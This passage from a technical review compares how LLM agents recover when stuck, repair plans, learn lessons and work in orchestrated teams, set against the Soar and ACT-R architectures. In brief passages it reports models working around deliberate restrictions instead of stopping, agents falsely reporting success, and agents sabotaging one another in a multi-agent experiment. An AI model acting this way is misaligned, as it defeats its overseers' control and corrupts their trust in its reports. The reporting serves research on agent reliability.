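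Reflexion has since become a standard baseline. *GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ReAct, the basic loop of reasoning and acting, on several sets of tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Reflexion raised the average score on simulated household tasks from 60.0 to 67.2 out of 100. On tasks that required shell commands, it made no difference for GPT-4.1 and slightly lowered the score for Qwen3-235B. The paper did not test an agent that retried without reflecting, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt.

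A reflection's usefulness also depends on how accurately the model diagnoses the failure. If the model attributes the failure to the password check when the fault is in the test database, the stored note will misdirect the next attempt.

### Choosing a recovery by the type of error

An agent should respond differently to a timeout, a badly formatted request and a discontinued service. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to tell such failures apart. They inserted errors from seven classes into recorded examples of tool use, cut each recording off at the failure and had GPT-5 write a suitable recovery. This gave them more than 50,000 examples, which they used to fine-tune four fairly small language models.

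PALADIN also has a bank of more than 55 sample failures, each paired with a recovery. When a tool fails, the system finds the most similar sample and carries out the paired recovery, such as retrying, reformatting the request, switching tools or stopping.

One of the four models was the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. With PALADIN, it recovered from 90% of failures instead of 24%, and it falsely reported success after 17% instead of 71%. Its runs averaged about 3.2 steps instead of 2.1, partly because a run ends early when the agent falsely reports success.

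The training and the bank of samples both helped the models recover. Llama 3.1, the weakest of the four models, recovered from 22% of failures before training, 49% after it, and 80% with the samples as well. The samples added 31 percentage points for Llama but only 15 for AM-Thinking, which had recovered best without help. Today's leading models are much stronger than any of these four, so they might gain less.

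In this experiment, GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used for training, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the results using guidelines that listed the expected recoveries. The high scores may therefore partly reflect a match with GPT-5's standards for a good recovery. Vuddanti and colleagues also report that PALADIN copes with kinds of error that were not in its training data, but this claim is hard to assess because nearly all the figures they give for it are identical to those from the main test.

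The error message may also be a poor guide to the cause. If an agent saves a file in the wrong folder, the error may not appear until ten steps later, when another program cannot find the file. Fan and Lan describe a newer system, AgentDebugX, that tries to trace a failure to its root cause before repairing it and running the task again.

A stuck agent should sometimes stop, particularly when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction rather than a fault. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that in most of the cases it found, its models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

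### Going back to an earlier state

Retrying does not undo the effects of the failed attempt. An agent may have changed a dozen files before it finds that its approach was wrong, and those changes can interfere with the next approach. *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording every model action, tool call and change to the environment in a history that software can rewind or branch, similar to Git's version history for code.

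Suppose an agent starts rewriting a database at step 10 and the tests fail at step 30. A supervising agent can branch from step 9, try another method there, and keep or discard the result without changing the original run.

Soar similarly tries a move on a copy of the blocks in a substate, but the result is only a prediction. A branch in Shepherd contains working copies of the files and programs, so the agent can run the tests and see whether they actually pass.

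However, software can restore only what it controls. *L3M* (2026) describes another system with rewinding and branching, which restores changed files from a journal. The system cannot undo a web request or take back code that the agent has already sent to another computer, so such actions still need permission checks.

Rewinding also removes the failed steps from the model's context. This could help, since the trading agents that Menon and colleagues tested tended to copy earlier mistakes. But without a note about what went wrong, the model is in the same situation as before and may well make the same choice.

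Yu and colleagues tested live supervision with pairs of coding agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent in a pair had to add one of two related features to the same program. The pairs succeeded on 28.8% of tasks, while a single agent that added both features in turn succeeded on 57.2%. A supervisor could then message the agents, restart one from a copy of the other's work, or abandon a stuck agent. With Claude Opus 4.7 as supervisor, the pairs' success rate rose to 54.7%.

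The supervised pairs were slightly less successful than the single agent but took 24 minutes on average instead of 28. Opus is a much stronger model than Haiku, and the experiment did not include Opus working alone. The supervisor mostly sent messages, which does not require a reversible history, so the result is better evidence for supervision than for rewinding.

Another experiment with Shepherd depended more directly on branching. The task was to improve a workflow, a fixed sequence of language-model calls, that had failed on some problems. A second model proposed changes, each paired with failed examples it should fix and successful ones it must not break. If a change first affected the sixth of ten calls, Shepherd could reuse the first five and rerun only the rest.

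On a set of programming problems, this raised the workflow's success rate from 30.7% to 51.0%. MetaHarness, a method that reran the whole workflow for every change, reached 40.0% and took nearly twice as long. Reusing the early calls saves time and removes some of the random variation between runs. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so after a complete rerun it may be unclear whether the change or chance caused a different result.

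### Repairing the broken part of a plan

An agent that abandons its whole plan after one failure may throw away a lot of good work. Xia and colleagues' system, GraSP, reduces this waste by recording which steps depend on which others. It builds a plan from a library of reusable procedures, called skills, such as "pick up an object". A language model proposes the steps, and the software links two steps when the effect of one satisfies a condition of the other.

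For example, an agent might have to put a clean mug and a pencil on a desk. Washing the mug requires holding it, and the mug should be clean before it goes on the desk. None of this affects the pencil. If the washing fails, GraSP has to reconsider the steps for the mug but can keep any it has already completed for the pencil.

GraSP checks a step's conditions before carrying it out and its effects afterwards. It classifies a failure as an unmet condition, an error during the step, a missing effect or a timeout. It then tries one or more of five repairs:

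| Repair | Example |
|---|---|
| Change the details of a step | Look in the second cupboard instead of the first. |
| Insert a missing step | Open the cupboard before taking the mug. |
| Replace a skill | Use the dishwasher instead of washing the mug by hand. |
| Change the links between steps | Fetch the pencil before the mug. |
| Skip a step | Do not wash a mug that is already clean. |

Each repair can change only a limited number of steps near the failure. If the repairs don't work, GraSP replans the rest of the task, and if that fails too, it switches to ReAct. It also uses ReAct from the start when its confidence estimate for the skills it has found is low. That estimate depends partly on how often similar choices have succeeded.

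The check after each step can catch some confident mistakes. If the model's output treats the mug as washed but the simulation still lists it as dirty, GraSP detects the missing effect. But the check depends on how well the effect is described. For example, "the tests pass" is easy to check, but the tests can pass when the agent hasn't fixed the bug.

Xia and colleagues tested GraSP with eight language models on household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and shell commands. GraSP scored higher than the alternatives in every combination of model and task, though sometimes by less than one point. With DeepSeek V3.2, GraSP averaged 80.6 on familiar types of household task, compared with 66.4 for ReAct.

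Most of that difference came from the skills rather than the repairs. Giving ReAct the same skills in a simple list raised its score to 74.9, which accounts for 8.5 of the 14.2 points. Taking the local repairs out of the full system lowered its score by 2.0 points, and replacing them with a complete new plan after each failure lowered it by 3.2. The repairs had a larger effect when a step's conditions were not met. GraSP recovered from 84% of those failures, compared with 62% when it replanned everything.

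GraSP's plans also cannot contain loops. This rules out one way of getting stuck, but it makes some ordinary work awkward, such as adjusting a setting and measuring the result until it is right. Code repair often follows this pattern, and an agent that repeatedly edits and tests code would need either a plan with a fixed number of rounds or an extension that allows loops.

### Learning from getting stuck

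To avoid repeating a problem they have recovered from, language-model agents usually store a lesson or a procedure. Soar instead uses chunking, which turns the reasoning that resolved an impasse into a rule.

Voyager and ExpeL, both from 2023, illustrate these approaches. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, writes programs for tasks such as crafting an item and saves them with short descriptions so it can reuse them. ExpeL uses records of earlier attempts to write general advice in ordinary language. Wray and colleagues consider this advice the closest match they found to knowledge compilation, the family of methods that includes chunking. But ExpeL needs a separate training stage, while Soar and ACT-R can learn during a task.

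Written advice can easily be too broad or too narrow. Suppose the tests for auth.ts failed because the test database was not running. The agent might save the lesson "start the database before running tests", which would waste time in projects that have no database, or "start the database before testing auth.ts", which would not help with other files whose tests need the database. Soar's chunking derives a rule's conditions from the facts that the agent's rules tested, although it can still leave out a condition that matters. A language model provides no such record of its reasoning, so the agent has to judge when the lesson applies.

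Trace, a system described in *Success Leaves Detours* (2026), comes closer to chunking. It starts from records of long tasks in which rewards were rare and much of the activity was useless. It estimates which facts each action required, then works backwards from a success and keeps only the actions that led to it. If an agent read a poster, tried two locked doors, found a key and opened a chest, the saved procedure would include finding the key but not reading the poster.

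Trace outperformed the strongest competing methods by 30.0% and 40.5% on its two main measures, and used fewer tokens. It still has to estimate the dependencies that Soar can trace exactly, but it can learn from records of behaviour without access to the rules or reasoning that produced them.

Useful lessons can still do harm if an agent accumulates too many. When Xia and colleagues gave an agent skills as a simple list, it did best with about three, and its performance fell by about 6% with eight. With the entire library, it scored 67.1, barely better than the 66.4 it scored with no skills. The problem is milder in Soar, where extra rules can slow the agent down, but rules whose conditions don't match don't affect its choices. In a language model, even irrelevant text in the context window can affect the output.

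Agents also need a way to drop lessons that turn out to be wrong. Fan and Lan describe SkVM, which turns skills into ordinary code and monitors how well they work. It gives stable code a larger role, rewrites code that fails repeatedly, and restores an earlier version if a change makes the code worse. This resembles the cautious way ACT-R introduces a new rule.

Developers can also train the language model on its successes and failures, but they have to work out which steps deserve the credit. A common method gives every step in a run the same credit, based on the final result. ACT-R has a similar difficulty when it divides a reward among rules. Yu and colleagues used Shepherd to assign credit more precisely. A second model picked a point in a run, and the system made four more attempts from that point, so any difference in the results had to come from what happened afterwards.

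The two methods used the same amount of computation, and the trained models were tested on command-line tasks. Qwen3.5 completed 34.2% of the tasks after ordinary training and 39.4% after training with branches. For Nemotron 3, the figures were 33.8% and 37.2%. Both models did better with branches, but the gains are uncertain because the reported margins of error are between three and four points.

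### How much of Soar's method these agents have

Each of these systems reproduces part of what Soar does at an impasse. Fan and Lan examined how the parts fit together by comparing ten cognitive architectures with eight general-purpose scaffolds and 42 more specialised systems, including PALADIN, Shepherd and GraSP. They finished selecting systems for the review on July 26, 2026.

They gave each comparison two codes. The first, from E1 to E4, describes how the new mechanism relates to the old one. E1 means the newer system's developers explicitly credit the older architecture. E2 means the new system has a similar structure, E3 means it does a similar job in a different way, and E4 means the two look alike but there is no evidence that one influenced the other.

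The other code describes how fully the new system implements the mechanism. At D0, the ideas are merely similar. At D1, the agent can call a function for the mechanism, and at D2, the system keeps an explicit record of the relevant information. At D3, a defined event automatically triggers the control action. At D4, experience also changes how the system makes such decisions later.

For Soar's response to an impasse, their results include these:

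| System | Code | Part it shares with Soar | Main parts missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALADIN | E3, D3 | The type of failure determines the recovery. | A protected place to work on the problem, and a learned rule |
| Shepherd | E2, D3 | Recovery can take place on a separate branch. | A defined type of impasse, and a learned rule |
| Reflexion | E3, D4 | Failure changes later behaviour. | A lesson derived from how the agent resolved a particular impasse |

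None of the systems Fan and Lan reviewed combines all four parts of Soar's method: classifying the impasse, working on it in a protected substate, returning a defined type of result, and compiling a rule that keeps the conditions for using it safely. They point out that when these parts are separate, an agent may change its files before anything has confirmed its diagnosis, and it may save a lesson without the conditions that made the lesson correct.

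Their method can also rule out gaps. They first listed a similar gap in how agents choose, check and repair skills, but removed it when they found that GraSP already combined those functions.

The codes are provisional because only one person assigned them, and another reader might classify some systems differently. The review covers only a selection of systems, so a system it left out might already have all four parts. A high code also doesn't mean that a system performs well. Reflexion has the highest D code in the table, but its lessons rarely help with a new task.

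Fan and Lan propose an experiment to test whether combining the four parts would make agents work better, but they do not claim that it would. The experiment would keep the language model, tools and budget the same and measure how often the agent recovers, repeats a failure or damages its earlier work. They would reject the idea if an agent that simply retries recovers just as well, or if the compiled rules cause harm.

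## Teams of agents under an orchestrator

A team of language-model agents can have a distinct supervisor, which ACT-R and Soar lack. This supervisor, called the orchestrator or lead agent, is a language model that divides a task among subagents. Each subagent runs in its own loop with its own context window. The lead agent can call a subagent much as it would any other tool. For example, Willison noted in 2025 that Claude Code could start a subagent through a tool call.

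### Dividing up a research question

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, from June 2025, describes the team of agents behind Claude's research feature. One example is a request for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched step by step and failed to find the answer, while the team succeeded by splitting up the search.

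The lead first makes a plan. *Anthropic Context Engineering* explains that the lead saves this plan outside its context window because the scaffold cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead then starts several subagents, which search in parallel. According to besthub.dev's *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperform Single Agents*, it gives each subagent a goal, an answer format and guidance on using tools, so that they don't duplicate work or leave gaps. For the board members, it might give each subagent ten companies and ask for a table of names. A simple factual question needs only one agent and three to ten tool calls.

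A subagent may read dozens of pages but returns only a summary of its findings. The lead agent can start more subagents until it has enough information. A separate citation agent then matches the findings to their sources.

The lead also has to deal with disagreements between subagents. Suppose one finds a director's name on a company's website, while another finds a news story about her resignation. The lead can choose between them or send a third subagent to check. But it normally sees only their reports, so if the first subagent doesn't mention that the web page is two years old, the lead won't have the fact that would settle the question.

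Microsoft's Magentic-One had already given its orchestrator more formal records in 2024. The orchestrator kept known facts, guesses and the plan in a task ledger. It used a progress ledger to record whether the team was making progress and which agent should act next.

### A thousand agents and a proof checker

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team. Its task was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is an integer greater than 2.

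The agents received 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The prompt instructed the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask about anything unclear. Anthropic gave no other guidance on how to organise the team. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work, and they submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where a grader checked them.

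The lead therefore did not have to settle every kind of dispute. Lean checks whether a proof is valid. The database can handle many agents writing at once, so if two helpers try to claim the same statement, it can accept one claim and refuse the other. But neither Lean nor the database can check whether the lead has divided the problem sensibly.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. In September, dozens of agents had taken 11 days to write the first such proof, with a researcher directing them and a platform designed for this kind of mathematics. The new team used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the earlier one, and its proof was a seventh as long. But it also had a newer model and 47 lemmas (smaller results) from the earlier proof, so the comparison cannot show how much the lead contributed.

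### How a subagent differs from a Soar substate

Soar's substates also separate part of a task from the level above, but they differ from subagents in what starts them, what they can see, what they return and what cancels them:

| | Soar substate | Subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The architecture creates it at an impasse. | The lead requests it. |
| View of the level above | Everything in the states above | The lead's instructions and any shared files |
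| What it may return | Changes to a higher state, such as a preference, which Soar can turn into a rule | Text and files |
| What cancels it | The end of the impasse, or a change in a fact it relied on | Usually its own final report, or else a limit, the lead or the user |

The lead agent starts a subagent when its model generates a request to do so. The scaffold has no general test for whether the lead needs help, so being stuck is neither necessary nor sufficient for delegation.

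The limited view saves space in the lead's context window, since a subagent can read 100,000 tokens of test logs and send back a paragraph. The disadvantage is that the lead has to know what the subagent will need. For example, a lead replacing a login system may have to keep existing users logged in. If it asks a subagent to "remove the old session code" without mentioning this requirement, the subagent may delete the code and log those users out. A Soar substate could read the requirement in the state above it.

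Some newer designs let subagents communicate with each other. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes teams in Claude Code whose members coordinate among themselves while working for a lead. A subagent can then also learn about the condition from another agent, but only if that agent mentions it.

Cancellation is also less reliable than in Soar. If a user decides halfway through that the payments pages no longer matter, a subagent working on them may continue until it finishes, unless the lead or the scaffold stops it. The subagent could then return changes that nobody wants.

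### What a team gains and what it costs

In Anthropic's internal research tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. According to Constellation Research's summary of Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many as a chat. A team therefore costs nearly four times as much as a single agent if the price per token is the same.

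The extra tokens may explain much of the gain. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. A fairer comparison would give the single agent as many tokens, although they might not all fit in one context window.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a comparison that includes token counts. A group of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They had a shared forum and no lead, but a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a particular part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

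The group found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3.2. But the independent agents had to look in the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in cost. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than using either alone.

Searching for flaws suits a team because one agent's failure does not spoil another's work. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, whose parts had to fit together. In one version of the prompt, one agent was the "CEO" and assigned work to the others. Having a CEO made little difference, and the games were bad under every version.

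Groups of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files, but many of their changes conflicted and never entered the finished program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided conflicts by each working in separate files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and merged most of their changes.

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues grouped the failures of multi-agent systems into poor design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of results. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues that tested 260 configurations and found that coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps have to happen in order.

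### Does a team need a lead?

Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that served several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a token budget that was too small for all of their jobs. The score was the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
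|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| Team with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Team without messages | 7% | 2% |

In larger teams, a higher proportion of agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took some action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Threaded cognition can work without an executive because the architecture makes the threads take turns, but these agents had to agree on priorities themselves.

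Adding a lead improved the results at every team size. In some versions, only the lead could change the jobs. In others, it could only give advice, rather like Norman and Shallice's supervisor, which was still better than having no lead. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent, but the largest teams did not.

That instruction may have mattered more than the lead. In another setting, four agents had to get code changes approved before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for a single agent. With a lead and a list of priorities, they reached 97%, but agents with the list but no lead did about as well.

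Instructions also helped in a simulated clinic, where agents had to find appointments for urgent patients. Sometimes the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book such a patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so the agents had often failed to act on information they had. More detailed instructions raised the success rate of teams without a lead from 70.5% to 95.3% across the whole clinic test, above the single agent's 84.3%.

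Each setting needed different instructions, much as EPIC's most successful supervisor suited only one pair of tasks. Paliskara and colleagues' agents served users with competing requests, but an orchestrator's subagents normally work towards one goal, so they may cooperate more easily.

### Voting on a million moves

A team can also settle disagreements by voting, but this can work badly when the agents know different things. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

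Voting is more useful when every voter has the same information and makes mistakes at random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier study, leading models that had to produce the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

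Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, to propose each move. The prompt included the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model returned a move and the resulting position, which ordinary software passed to the next call.

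For every step, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. To see why this helps, suppose that each answer is correct with probability *p* and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. The correct answer can win with the sequence right, wrong, right, right, right, which has probability *p*⁴(1 − *p*). Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁴*p*. The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely as the second.

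Every winning sequence has a reverse like this, and the factor is always the same because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. If the required lead is *k* votes, the probability that the correct answer wins is therefore:

*P* = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If the model is right on 99.9% of moves, a run without voting would contain about 1,000 mistakes. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives a 35% chance of a perfect run. Requiring a lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. Going from two to three requires only about one more call per move.

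This method is practical only because each call makes one move. If each call made 1,000 moves, about 37% of the answers would be completely correct. At 10,000 moves per call, only about one answer in 22,000 would be completely correct, and the software would need a very large number of calls to find correct answers that match.

The system solved the puzzle without error. Meyerson and colleagues also had it discard badly formatted answers and those that reached 750 tokens, because these tended to come from confused reasoning. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

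### What voting assumes

The calculation assumes that one mistake does not make another more likely. This was nearly true here. In two runs on the same 10,000 sample moves, the model got no move wrong both times. But step 10,241 of the full puzzle needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some answers treated disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, as the top one, and so moved disk 13 onto that peg even though disk 2 was on top. Two versions of this mistake gave different final positions, so the software counted them as different answers, which made it easier for the correct one to get ahead.

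When a model is wrong more often than right, collecting more votes from it makes matters worse. If the correct answer has a 40% chance on each vote and competes with one wrong answer, it has only a 23% chance of being the first to lead by three votes.

Agents that share a model often behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make shared mistakes less likely, and expect more varied agents to help too.

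The method also depends on someone already knowing how to divide up the task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so their experiment tested whether the model could follow a plan, not whether it could make one. Psychologists found this puzzle useful because it required people to remember unfinished goals. The strategy removes that requirement, because the previous move and the current position determine the next move.

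In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose ways to split up each problem and vote on them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers. This method would be harder to apply to a task like replacing a login system, because there may be many reasonable ways to divide the work, and two correct pieces of code rarely match exactly. The software would need another way to decide which answers are equivalent, perhaps by using a language model.

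### Who supervises the orchestrator?

Kieras and colleagues criticised theories of a general executive for leaving its decisions unexplained, and an orchestrator is open to a similar objection. It is a language model running in the same kind of loop as its subagents, so it too can lose part of its goal or make a bad plan without any signal that something is wrong. If a supervisor is supposed to solve those problems, adding an orchestrator partly moves them from the subagents to the orchestrator.

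Control problems may still be easier to handle in the lead agent, because it reads short reports instead of every search result and its context fills more slowly. It can also notice conflicts that the subagents cannot see. In an Anthropic experiment, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. All the models tested soon treated the other agents as saboteurs and began to sabotage them in return. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

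An orchestrator that had received all three requests could have spotted the contradiction before any work began. But it would have had to ask the people who made the requests which language to use, because the requests gave no basis for choosing.

Ordinary software can take over some of the supervision. In the September project on Fermat's Last Theorem, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work. Moving to a platform called Prove2Me solved this by providing a better record of the work rather than a more capable lead agent. The platform linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, so an agent could look up which statements were ready to prove.

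The November team managed without that platform, but its lead had some supervision. The scaffold sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. These may have helped the lead persist, but they gave it no feedback on the quality of its plan.

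## Systems that join Soar or ACT-R to a language model

Some researchers have connected a language model to Soar or ACT-R, hoping to combine the model's broad knowledge with the architecture's explicit control. In systems that use Soar, the architecture usually still selects each action and stores what the agent learns. The language model supplies knowledge that a programmer would otherwise have to write as rules. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a typical division of work. A Soar agent coordinates the conversation, the robot's actions and the learning, and queries a language model for common sense and for translation between words and symbols. However, if Soar acts on the answers without checking them, the language model effectively makes some of the choices.

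### Asking a model to break a tie

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CogRec*, describe a recommendation system that joins Soar to the language model DeepSeek-V3. The model writes about 500 starting rules, translates each user's history and request into symbols, and answers a query whenever Soar reaches an impasse. Soar matches the rules, selects operators and keeps any new rule that results. In one example, the system is choosing a film:

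1. Several science-fiction films suit the user. Soar has no basis for choosing between them, so it declares a tie.
2. A translation program turns the contents of working memory into a prompt. The prompt gives the user's profile, the goal, the candidates and the reason for the impasse, and asks for a choice with numbered reasons.
3. The model recommends *Blade Runner 2049*, because the user's history suggests a taste for cyberpunk and the film is cyberpunk.
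4. The translation program turns the two reasons into conditions and the recommendation into an action.
5. Soar's chunking replaces the particular user, film and genre with variables, and stores the result as a rule.

The learned rule is:

*If a user prefers a genre and a candidate belongs to that genre, propose that candidate.*

Fan and Lan found no complete response to an impasse in any of the agents they reviewed. CogRec comes close to one, but it takes a rule's conditions from the language model's explanation, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Soar normally finds these conditions by tracing which facts its own rules tested.

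The rule also doesn't seem to break the tie, at least in the simplified form that Hu and colleagues print. It marks a film as acceptable, but all the tied films were already acceptable. To choose, Soar would need a preference that ranks one film above the others, such as "best".

Hu and colleagues measured how often the item a user chose next was among the system's top ten recommendations. On MovieLens, a set of about a million film ratings, the rate was 31.2% for CogRec, 29.0% for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and 29.6% for GPT4Rec, the strongest competitor. CogRec also beat GPT4Rec by about 1.4 percentage points on Amazon film reviews and on Yelp's reviews of local businesses. Soar without a language model scored only 5.1% on MovieLens, but it had about 20 handwritten rules and could not learn. Much of CogRec's accuracy therefore seems to come from the language model.

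When Hu and colleagues turned off chunking in CogRec, its accuracy fell nearly to that of DeepSeek-V3 alone. This is surprising because the agent could still ask the model at every impasse. Stored rules may have made its choices more consistent, but the experiment does not test this. They also call CogRec's reasoning far more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, but none of their experiments tests its explanations, so this claim rests on their worked example.

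### When a wrong answer becomes a rule

The language model might recommend a film because the user has watched another by the same director, even though the user hated that one. Soar could then learn to recommend a director's other films to anyone who has seen one, whether or not they enjoyed it.

Hu and colleagues do not describe any check on the model's answer before Soar stores it as a rule. They rely on the detailed prompt to make mistakes less likely. Once a faulty rule settles the choice, Soar no longer reaches the impasse that would make it consult the model again, so it can repeat the mistake with no sign that anything is wrong. CogRec queried the model much less often as it gained experience, which saves time and money, but wrong rules could reduce queries just as well as correct ones.

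Soar can recover from a faulty rule without deleting it. *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (Laird, 1988) proposed correcting the agent's decisions instead of its long-term knowledge, which requires no change to the architecture. In the film example, the agent could learn a second rule that rejects films by a director whose work the user has rated badly. Soar would still propose the film but not select it. This works only if something, such as a low rating, reveals the mistake and the agent has rules for responding to it.

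### Checking answers before using them

A safer approach is to test the model's answer before acting on it. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a Soar agent that learns new tasks for a simulated office robot by combining its own knowledge with a person's instructions and answers from a language model. Many of those answers were unusable, so a person had to correct them. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version of the agent that finds many of the problems itself.

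The language model suggests a goal for each object, such as "the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed". The agent checks the suggestion, plans how to achieve the goal, acts and learns. A person names the overall task and, in some runs, approves the goals.

For each object, GPT-3 generates several possible goals. The agent simulates using each goal to check whether it can interpret the sentence, see the objects mentioned and perform the necessary actions. If it finds a problem, it sends GPT-3 a specific objection, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet", and gets new suggestions. GPT-4 then picks the most reasonable of the remaining goals. If a person is supervising, the agent asks them for a yes or no before using that goal.

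Kirk and colleagues compared this method with the earlier one, which used prompt templates without the checks:

| Task | Goals achieved alone: templates | Goals achieved alone: new method | Words from a person to reach 100%: templates | Words from a person to reach 100%: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a kitchen | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
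| Organise an office | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

Most of the improvement came from the checks and repairs. Generating more suggestions and having GPT-4 choose among them, without any checks, did not improve results on any task. Between 58% and 85% of GPT-3's suggestions were unusable, depending on the task. A current model would probably make fewer bad suggestions, but it would still need information about what this robot can see and grip.

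The agent can check whether a goal is possible, but not whether the person wants it. In the kitchen, every goal the agent used was one that somebody could reasonably want, but it could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one. When Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table and counter were dirty, the agent achieved 92.5% of the goals. Without that information or a person's approval, it could learn to put dirty mugs away as if they were clean.

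The agent used about 138,000 tokens to learn to tidy the kitchen while a person supervised its goals. The second time, the person only had to say "tidy kitchen", and the agent achieved every goal without using the language model. But Kirk and colleagues do not report a second attempt after unsupervised learning, which would have shown how many mistakes the agent had stored.

### Having a model write the rules

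A language model can also write the rules that control Soar. As a step toward this, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) used a model to turn a problem described in ordinary language into a partly formal specification for an existing reasoning system (*Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*).

In *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI*, Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write an ACT-R rule for choosing a bus route when it is snowing and traffic is heavy. The rule captured the idea but contained redundant parts. The researchers questioned whether a model could keep a large set of rules consistent, and thought it would still need an architecture to resolve conflicts between the rules.

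In *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes complete Soar programs, including the preferences that determine which operator Soar selects. Soar runs each program, then a language model, in a separate call, reviews the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the cycle repeats.

They tested this on 100 water-jug puzzles. In the classic version, the player must measure out exactly 1 litre using a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug. One solution is to fill the small jug and pour it into the large one, then fill the small jug again and pour until the large one is full. This leaves 1 litre in the small jug.

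With a small Gemini model, the system solved 86% of the puzzles. A larger Gemini model, given one example and one attempt, solved 55%. With Qwen models, the figures were 91% and 66%. Neither model wrote a working program without an example.

A basic handwritten program solved 84% of the puzzles, almost as many as the Gemini version. It solved every puzzle except some of the hard two-jug ones, of which it solved 47%, compared with 87% for the Qwen version. But the Qwen version failed on a few of the easier puzzles. The Qwen version's main advantage was speed, as its successful programs needed about 16 decisions on average, while the handwritten one needed about 27,000.

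That comparison makes the new rules look better than they are, because the handwritten program had no real strategy. A 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug can hold at most 24 combinations of whole litres, so a short conventional search program could find the quickest solution almost immediately, but Yuan and colleagues did not compare their system with one.

The models' prompts also included the handwritten program, and the models could look up Soar's official examples, including some for this puzzle. The 86% success rate therefore measures how well a model can adapt and improve an existing program more than how well it can write one from a description.

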